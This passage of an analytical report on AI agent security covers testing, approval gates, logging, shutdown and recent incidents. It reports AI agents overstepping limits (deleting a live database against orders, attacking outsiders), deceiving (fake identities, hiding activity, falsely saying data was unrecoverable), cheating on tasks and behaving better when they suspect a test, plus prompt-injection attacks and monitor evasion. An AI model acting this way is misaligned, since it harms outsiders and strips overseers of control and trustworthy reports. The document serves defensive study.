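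The DeepMind experiments show this. When the swarm ran on three weaker Gemini models, it broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts each. Taken alone, that result would give an upper bound of 3% on the share of scenarios that can be broken. Against the same target, the swarm that ran on Argon broke 13 scenarios with 150 attempts each and 34 with all 320.

Attackers also learn from one target to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm failed in 35% of scenarios when it started with no notes on earlier successes and could not add any. It failed in 5% when Kurakin and colleagues let it record what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

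Testers can make a valid statistical claim about attackers if they count whole attacks instead of messages. In the test of Argon, each scenario was one trial of a particular attacker with a particular budget. The attacker succeeded in 34 of 100 trials, which implies that it would break between 25% and 44% of similar scenarios. This result doesn't show how often a better attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

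### Why results may not carry over to deployment

Test environments are simpler than the companies where agents are deployed. Reflection's harness cut every tool's output to 2,000 characters, but a supplier's contract might run to 20 pages. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the attacker controlled one passage of text and the agent had one turn to respond. Such a test would miss an attack in which a supplier plants a false note in the purchasing agent's memory in March and exploits it in September.

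Some simplifications make an agent look less secure than it is. The contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a real fraudster would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. That seems right for attackers with the same skill and patience, but the later swarm results suggest that it is not a limit on what attackers in general can do.

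The tested system may also differ from the one the company runs. Reflection's harness includes a short instruction telling the model to treat the output of tools as data. In tests against one fixed attack, this instruction cut the attack rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for a model called Inkling 1T and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam, with only a small drop in completed tasks. A deployer who rewrites the agent's instructions and leaves this one out may therefore be running an agent that nobody has tested.

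A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without this information, it is hard to know how far to discount the audit.

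*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment.

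An agent's ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem when testing its own conduct than when testing its response to prompt injection. If the purchasing agent distrusts a planted payment request, the company benefits whether the agent suspects a tester or a thief. But if the agent splits invoices to avoid approval only when it thinks nobody is checking, a test could miss the behaviour. A developer can reduce the risk by using realistic mail and supplier names. Reflection also compares how often Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary conversations. Similar rates are reassuring, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

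Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that had tried to attack real people during a test. In replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. A developer who dismissed every failure in which the agent mentioned a test would lose some of the most useful results.

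### What testing does well

Testing is still very good at finding specific faults that someone can then fix. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers in shadow mode, meaning it worked alongside the existing process without making the decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated test showed that the cause was a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, not the software vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

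A test can also refute a claim of security with a single example. If the developer says that the purchasing agent never changes bank details because of an email, one email that gets it to do so disproves the claim. This requires a record of what happened, but no assumptions about probability or independence. The work of Nasr and colleagues was valuable for this reason, although it could not have shown that any of the twelve defences was secure.

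Comparisons between models are fairly reliable when the tasks, attacks and harness stay the same. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises the sharp differences between models in the 2026 contest, where participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest, and the number of people who attacked a model did not explain its score. A company choosing between these two models would have had a sound reason to prefer Opus, even if it distrusted both absolute rates.

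Attacks that work on the strongest models also tend to work on weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Testers with a small budget might therefore start with attacks that have broken a strong model.

Fixed attacks remain useful for catching regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. The developer can keep every attack that has fooled the purchasing agent and rerun them all after each update. If a new version fails on 30 of 949 attacks and the old one failed on three, something has clearly gone wrong.

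Small regressions are much harder to detect. The developer would need about 23,500 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Few companies will run that many for a minor update, so a low failure rate could easily double without anyone noticing.

### Simulation and continuous testing as remedies

More realistic simulation can reduce the gap between the test and the workplace. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios for regulated industries from a structured description of each industry's rules, then checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. Their method covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for the common approach of inventing different kinds of customer, but it did not clearly beat asking a model to write scenarios. Even the best method left more than half of the requirements untested, and the researchers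 write that such simulations provide "statistical evidence rather than formal guarantees".

A limited trial with real work avoids some of the problems of simulation. Reflection and the testing company Andon Labs have put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Beam finds suppliers, sets prices and arranges deliveries. Andon Labs caps its spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Because these limits would stop many harmful actions, the testers count attempted actions as well as completed ones. They plan to turn selected moments into simulations they can replay many times with different models.

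The manufacturer could do something similar by letting the purchasing agent read real mail for a month while the finance system held every payment for approval. This would be a good test of ordinary errors. If all 400 payments were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.75%, at least for a month with similar suppliers and contracts. But the trial would test security poorly because it would include few attacks, only two if the agent read 200 documents and one in 100 was hostile.

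Continuous testing accounts for changes in both the agent and the attacks against it. The developer can run the fixed attacks after every update and commission an adaptive attack before a major release. The developer should also add new attacks to the collection as they appear, and the organisers of the Gray Swan contest aim to provide updates every quarter. Strictly, however, each new version of the agent has no clean trials until it is tested. The developer can count earlier results only by assuming that the update did not affect them, which is often what the test was supposed to establish.

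An agent needs new tests even if it never changes, because attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacking swarm in 73% of scenarios when the swarm ran on the same model, but in only 34% when the swarm ran on the newer Gemini 4 Argon. A deployer that tested its agent before Argon existed would have had an accurate result that was soon out of date.

Most companies could not repeat the strongest tests themselves. According to Kurakin and colleagues, researchers rarely publish their adaptive attackers because they legitimately worry that criminals would use them. Gray Swan likewise withholds most of the attacks from its contest, but will test a model against the full set on request. The manufacturer would probably have to rely on its developer or an outside tester. It would need to ask which attacker they used, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether they tested the agent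 with the manufacturer's own tools and permissions.

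## Supervising agents in operation and responding to incidents

Once an agent is working, its deployer can learn things that no test showed, but any mistakes now have real costs. Staged deployment limits those costs by giving the agent a little authority at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended this in July, advising organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It set no numerical thresholds, so the manufacturer would have to choose its own. For example:

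| Stage | What the purchasing agent may do | Evidence for the next step | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read quotes and contracts, and write comparisons for buyers | Buyers check 600 extracted terms and find no errors; the logs cover every run | The agent opens files unrelated to its task |
| Drafts | Prepare emails, contract changes and payments for an employee to release | 400 correct drafts; employees catch most of the faulty drafts the company plants | A draft follows a hidden instruction |
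| Small payments | Pay registered suppliers up to $500 | Three months of reconciled accounts, an adaptive attack test and a successful shutdown drill | A payment nobody can explain, or a gap in the logs |
| Larger payments | Pay registered suppliers just under $5,000 | Repeated tests and drills, to keep the limit | Any of the above, or a new model or tool that nobody has tested |

The evidence has to be relevant to the authority the company gives the agent. The 600 correct terms put an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of reading errors, but they provide little evidence about fraud. The company therefore needs to test the agent against attacks before letting it pay anyone.

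Reducing the agent's authority should be easier than increasing it, because raising the limit too early can lose the company money it never recovers, while an unnecessary return to drafts takes up some of the buyers' time. The finance system could return the agent to drafts automatically whenever the model changes, and let only the head of purchasing restore the limit.

### Which actions need a person's approval

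*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Rules block dangerous actions and let low-risk ones through, and everything else goes to a person.

The dollar value of an action can be a poor guide to the damage it causes. If an agent orders $6,000 of brackets by mistake and the supplier accepts cancellations for a week, the company can cancel and lose almost nothing. A $600 payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within minutes.

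A company can estimate when approval is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss the company could not recover and r the cost of the review. On average, a review pays for itself when:

p × c × L > r

Checking a payment for five minutes at $40 an hour costs about $3.33. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the check is worthwhile when more than about $6,700 is at stake. A company that could not survive a smaller loss should check smaller payments too.

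### Why people approve dangerous actions

Reviewers may notice far fewer than half of dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers rejected. At that rate, the threshold for a worthwhile check would rise from $6,700 to about $24,500.

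Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but testers missed most of the commands even when fresh. They may have found the commands hard to read, or cared less because they were not working on their own projects.

Unclear approval requests also cause problems in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effects clear. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

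A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence for giving an agent more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Suppose the manufacturer's employees approve 400 drafts and find no errors. The upper bound on the agent's error rate is 0.75% if they notice every error, but about 5.5% if they notice only 13.6% of errors. The company can estimate the share of errors employees notice by planting faulty drafts, as long as the finance system blocks any that an employee approves.

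Automated review did much better than human review in Anthropic's experiment. A classifier, an AI model that checks each proposed action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and people had caught only 6 of those. Adding a human check of every action would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the automated product, and the harmful commands were easier to spot than many harmful payments would be. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no such advantage for automated review. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the seven, compared with about 46% for an automated reviewer.

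A third group in Yan's study set standing rules and did worst, letting through about 60% of the unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a person approved them when asked. A rule protects better if it leaves no decision for later, so the manufacturer should choose "never" for changes to bank details by the agent.

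The two studies suggest saving human attention for a few consequential decisions, but they don't establish whether people or software review better in general. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to give plans more thought, though many of those rejections may be about quality rather than danger.

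Better approval requests could also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links an action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. An employee releasing a $4,500 payment would then see that the agent had already paid $4,500 on the same invoice.

Refusals also need a lasting effect. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The purchasing agent's harness could similarly pause the whole task after repeated refusals.

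### Logs and alerts

A useful log lets someone reconstruct why the agent acted. For each payment, it should record the model version, the documents the agent had read, the tool request, the permission check, any human approval and the result. An investigator who saw only the entry "purchasing agent paid $4,900" would not know that an email had supplied the account number. The company should store the logs where the agent cannot edit them.

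Anomaly detection compares new activity with normal activity. The manufacturer might ask for an alert when the agent pays an account for the first time, uses an unfamiliar tool or makes several times its usual number of payments. Such alerts work best for sudden changes. A false invoice for an ordinary amount may look normal, so the manufacturer still needs to compare payments with deliveries.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose one of the agent's 400 monthly payments is fraudulent, and the detector flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 2% of genuine ones. On average, it would raise about eight false alarms and 0.9 true ones a month, so only about one alert in ten would be real. If nobody has time to investigate nine alerts a month properly, the company is back to approving payments carelessly.

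Large developers face this problem on a much greater scale. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models in testing because of the volume of data. The US agencies' October guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone, which makes sense because a monitor and an agent may share weaknesses. The manufacturer can use its bank statement as a simple independent check.

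### Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

The company can stop new actions by revoking the agent's credentials for the mailbox, database and finance system. This works even if the harness keeps running, provided each system immediately rejects the old credentials and any cached permissions. Shutting down the harness stops the model from planning further steps. Neither measure cancels payments already queued at the bank, so someone has to cancel those separately.

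Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company that fails to grasp the scope of an incident could suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If the manufacturer can tell that only contract edits are affected, it can block those edits and let the agent continue comparing quotes. If it can't tell, it should suspend all of the agent's authority, and buyers need to be able to do the work by hand in the meantime.

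Rollback means restoring an earlier state. The manufacturer can restore a contract from a saved version, delete an unsent email and replace the agent's memory with a copy made before the incident. It should keep a copy of the altered memory as evidence. Restoring the whole database to Monday's version would also erase Tuesday's genuine changes, so it is better to record every edit so that it can be reversed separately.

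Rollback must also cover decisions the agent made based on false information. For example, deleting a false note about approved price rises from the agent's memory prevents further errors, but the company must still find every contract the agent changed because of the note.

Some harm is permanent. A company can't take back a confidential price once a competitor has seen it, and a bank may be unable to recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn. Cancelling an order that the agent placed by mistake doesn't restore steel the supplier has already cut, and deleted records are lost if the company has no backup. Actions that can cause permanent harm need stronger controls beforehand, because a fast response can only prevent more of them.

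Delaying some irreversible actions gives people time to cancel them. If the finance system releases payments 24 hours after the agent requests them, an employee who notices a fraudulent payment within that time can cancel it. Most genuine suppliers could probably tolerate the extra day. Delaying an urgent order, however, could halt production.

### How response time affects the loss

For repeated harmful actions at a steady rate, the loss before the agent stops is approximately:

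loss = harmful actions per hour × loss per action × (detection time + response time)

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone or something recognises the problem. Response time runs from then until the actions stop. Suppose a compromised purchasing agent makes a $4,900 payment every ten minutes, and no other limit applies:

| Detection time | Response time | Payments | Loss |
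|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 30 | $147,000 |
| 4 hours | 1 minute | About 24 | About $118,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 7 | $34,300 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | About 1 | About $4,900 |

If detection takes four hours and response takes one, cutting detection to ten minutes prevents more than three-quarters of the loss, while cutting response to one minute prevents only a fifth.

Waiting for permission can take longer than the shutdown. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, urged organisations in December to tighten access and arrange authorisation in advance. The manufacturer could authorise any member of the finance team to suspend the agent without first finding the head of purchasing. A false alarm would delay some payments, but the manufacturer should not blame the employee who raised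 it.

The rate of action matters as much as the time. If the agent paid once a minute, every loss in the table would be about ten times as large. A limit of one payment an hour would reduce the $147,000 loss to about $24,500. A total daily limit of $10,000 would hold the loss to two payments a day, or $9,800, even if nobody noticed.

The formula does not suit a single catastrophic act. If the agent sends the entire price database to a competitor in one email, halting the agent even one second later is too late to prevent the leak.

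### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their limits during training and evaluation. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test such agents with little human supervision, but they may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) encouraged all organisations using these systems to adopt the practices. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices align with NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

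| Stage | Key practices | Possible use by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | Practise suspending the agent during working hours |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. | Submit a forbidden test payment and confirm that an alert arrives |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. | Copy the logs and memory, revoke the keys and cancel queued payments |
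| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Fix the fault and restart the agent at the draft stage |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Phone the suppliers whose contracts changed |

Much of this is ordinary security work, but the assumption that the agent itself may look for gaps is newer. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations frequently. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and writing a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically.

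Some of the advice, such as preventing an agent from copying its model's weights, is barely relevant to the manufacturer. Other parts would take little effort to adopt. The agencies recommend giving agents instructions with clear limits and setting criteria in advance for the severity of incidents. They also define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent splits an invoice and an employee happens to stop both halves, the manufacturer should investigate even though it lost nothing.

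The decision to restart a stopped agent needs particular care, because the stoppage creates pressure to resume work. Johnson reports that the guidance calls for executives to learn about the relevant risks and then be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. For the manufacturer, that means involving someone who can weigh the cost of delayed purchases against the risk of another incident.

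### Control incidents and attacks

The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection. This helps developers study why a model exceeded its limits on its own, but a deployer facing an unexplained payment usually cannot tell at first whether prompt injection caused it.

The first response should therefore be the same for both. The manufacturer should suspend the agent's payments, preserve the evidence and contact the bank before it classifies the incident. If it then finds that a hidden instruction in an email prompted the payment, it should search for the same text in other emails and check what other agents did after reading them. If it finds no attacker, it should ask the developer whether the same model has acted this way elsewhere.

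Some incidents are caused by both an attack and the agent's own behavior. An attacker might instruct the purchasing agent to pay a false $9,000 invoice, and the agent might decide without instruction to split the payment to avoid approval. Blocking the sender would not fix the control problem that the split revealed, so a company that assigned each incident only one cause could easily leave the other unfixed.

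A deployer that followed only the October practices could also miss attacks when counting incidents. The manufacturer should keep one register for attacks and other incidents, and allow "unknown" as the first entry for the cause. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also includes both. It announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

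### Help for affected third parties

An agent can also harm an organisation that never chose to use it. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The practices recommend coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents to the organisation running the agent. Notifying government could bring in an authority able to help, and sharing information publicly could help other victims recognise what happened to them.

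But the criticism is reasonable, because the guidance is voluntary and addresses the organisation running the agent. Unless a law or contract requires that organisation to act, the victim depends on it to notice the incident, identify who was affected and share what it knows. The ten practices do not include a separate plan for the victim's response. NIST's list of future work also includes clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, which suggests that the guidance does leave a gap.

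Suppose the purchasing agent finds an old password in an email, logs in to Harlow Steel's billing portal and changes several orders. Harlow sees a valid login and may not suspect an agent. It can revoke the password and restore its own records, but it needs the manufacturer to identify the orders, give the time of each change and confirm that the agent has stopped. If the manufacturer did not log those actions, it will not be able to give Harlow the missing information, even if it has promised to coordinate.

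## Technical and organisational causes of recent incidents

Some causes of incidents are technical, meaning that a control was missing or did not work. Others are organisational, as when someone grants too much access or nobody has to review an old decision. The two overlap, because a person chose or omitted every control. To decide what to change after an incident, an organisation can ask what would stop it from happening again. A software fix is sometimes enough, but the organisation may also have to change who makes decisions, what people must check or what they must report.

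### A leak that a patch closed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can search a user's email and the company files the user has permission to open. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot known as EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email together with confidential files and send some of the files' contents out in a web address that loaded automatically.

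Microsoft had filters in Copilot to catch planted instructions and block suspicious links, but researchers at Aim Security got past both. The flaw came from Microsoft's decision to combine outsiders' emails and internal files in a single input to Copilot. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

Better engineering alone would probably have prevented this incident. No customer had approved anything unwise, and the fix reached all customers without any action on their part. However, it closed one attack route, and an assistant with the same combination of abilities may have others.

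### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications, often for people who don't program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with it and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

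Lemkin's instruction was all that protected the database, because the agent could change live data as easily as test data. Replit had chosen to sell the product in that state. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would separate the two kinds of data automatically and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Programmers were already keeping test and live data apart long before AI agents existed. That separation would have protected the records however the agent interpreted the instruction, so better engineering would probably have prevented this incident too.

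An incident in early 2026 is harder to blame on a product. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) is a first-hand account by Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud, and let the agent run commands that could create or destroy servers. To save a little money, he put the new site in the same set-up as the community's course platform, against the agent's advice.

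The agent created duplicate servers because it lacked the file listing what already existed. While cleaning up, it used an older list that included the live course platform, and deleted the platform too. Two and a half years of students' work disappeared, along with the automatic backups. Grigorev had seen the agent's proposal, thought it sounded logical and did not stop it. Amazon's support staff restored the database about a day later.

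Grigorev then added protection against deletion and stored backups separately. Those measures might have saved the data by themselves, but Grigorev, who had accepted the agent's plan, also had the authority to switch them off. He therefore now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. This meant taking back authority he had delegated, whereas Replit could fix its fault for every customer by changing a default.

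### A cyber test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, it asked agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access, partly so they could download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations.

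Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten. In the worst run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the model first tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It tried to plant malicious code in a GitHub project run by developers unconnected with the test, expecting the machine to download it.

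The model submitted the code under a false identity and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. In a sealed-off environment, an outside developer examined other code the model had uploaded, and warned the maintainers. The model then created a second identity to vouch for the change. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents in later runs found and used accounts that one agent had left behind, with public messages offering to cooperate.

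The test lacked two technical controls: a restriction on which outside sites the agents could act on, and monitoring while the test ran. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so detection took up to three days, and a faster shutdown would have made little difference.

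The institute traces the missing controls to its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, the task description also contained an error that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

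UK AISI announced tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block an action. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and must check that the intended route to a solution works. The institute notified GitHub and the users involved, and began auditing past tests for similar conduct. By October, internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

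The procedural changes matter because the institute already knew how to restrict a network and used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Engineering this test better would have protected these developers, but the next cyber test would still have started with an open connection.

### How much the model contributed

The follow-up investigations partly support the view that the main cause was a model willing to deceive strangers, rather than the network or the institute's procedures. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the worst run in a simulation and resumed it just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly, it usually answered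 that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task.

They then added a section to the summary that explicitly forbade the attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). Operators would more often put such an order in the model's main instructions, where it might work better. Even so, a written prohibition that fails this often is a poor substitute for removing the access.

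Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. If that is right, a warning can help before an agent commits to a plan, but an operator who finds the agent halfway through should cut off its access instead of reasoning with it.

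Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it did not proceed:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
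| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows show why a model's reason for not attacking matters. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly recognised that the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much this suspicion contributed to the improvement. Astra's figure is uncertain because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

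Mythos 5 was a cause of the incident, and its developer could partly address that cause through training. UK AISI could not retrain the model, but it could control the environment. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Accidental internet access at Anthropic and OpenAI

UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate group of incidents in which a configuration error gave Claude internet access during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and models attacked real systems in four incidents.

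Some of these attacks succeeded. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the partner had configured the network to isolate the tests as intended. But the partner's error went unnoticed for months. One incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Besides the technical fix, people had to look for past attacks and tell the organisations affected.

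Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and added more thorough monitoring. It also set requirements for partners to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and started a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. The monitoring may need support from other controls. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents and found that those designed to block actions in real time reliably caught such behaviour. Another type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

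OpenAI had a containment failure in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, which suggests that OpenAI had previously allowed some connection or relied on a barrier that was too weak. Its strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

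OpenAI also began to require safety cases (assurance cases about safety) and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff or to release. Someone must now justify giving a model wider access before it happens, though this requirement would not have kept the research model offline. A halt system can stop a job in seconds, but someone with authority had to decide to keep the company's most important work stopped for 11 days.

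### Which faults needed more than a technical fix

Sorting the faults by what it took to close them gives this comparison:

| Case | Closed by a technical fix | Needed a change in authority, procedure or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The route by which Copilot could leak data | Little or nothing |
| Replit | The agent's access to live data during development | Little, once Replit had changed the default |
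| DataTalks.Club | Unprotected data and backups | The agent's authority to run destructive commands |
| UK AISI | Unrestricted connections and the lack of live monitoring | Internet access by default, and tasks that nobody had checked |
| Anthropic | The open connection in its partner's tests | Requirements for partners, and a wider search for past incidents |
| OpenAI | The model's route to the internet | Review before a model gets wider use |

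A technical control could have blocked the worst action in every case. This is a strong reason to spend on engineering first, and it fits the advice to treat a model as an untrusted component. The missing controls were ordinary ones that predate AI agents, namely separate databases, protected backups and restricted networks. The organisations could have used them without waiting for new research.

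The best argument for looking at organisational causes is that when a well-known control is missing, someone has usually decided against it or nobody was responsible for asking about it. But any bug can be traced to some management decision, such as not hiring another tester. A stricter test is to count a cause as organisational only if the fault would probably return after the technical repair alone. Replit's repair was probably enough, since every new application now starts with separate data. A repair limited to UK AISI's one test would not have been, because the old default would have applied to the next test.

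Removing the purchasing agent's permission to edit bank details, for example, fixes that fault only while the permission stays off. If any buyer can ask the IT department to restore it, the company has to change who may approve such a request.

### What so few incidents can show

These cases are a poor sample of agent incidents. They became public because a researcher, a customer or the organisation itself published them. When a company quietly restores a backup, the public does not learn of the incident. Four of the six also come from coding or from tests in which models were told to break into something. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. Nobody can estimate from these cases how often a purchasing agent will misbehave, or whether technical faults are more common than organisational ones.

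Calculating an incident rate requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which organisations rarely publish. UK AISI did publish this count, and its data show that Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. But these rates are hard to generalise, because the runs shared a flawed set-up and some agents reused what other agents had left behind.

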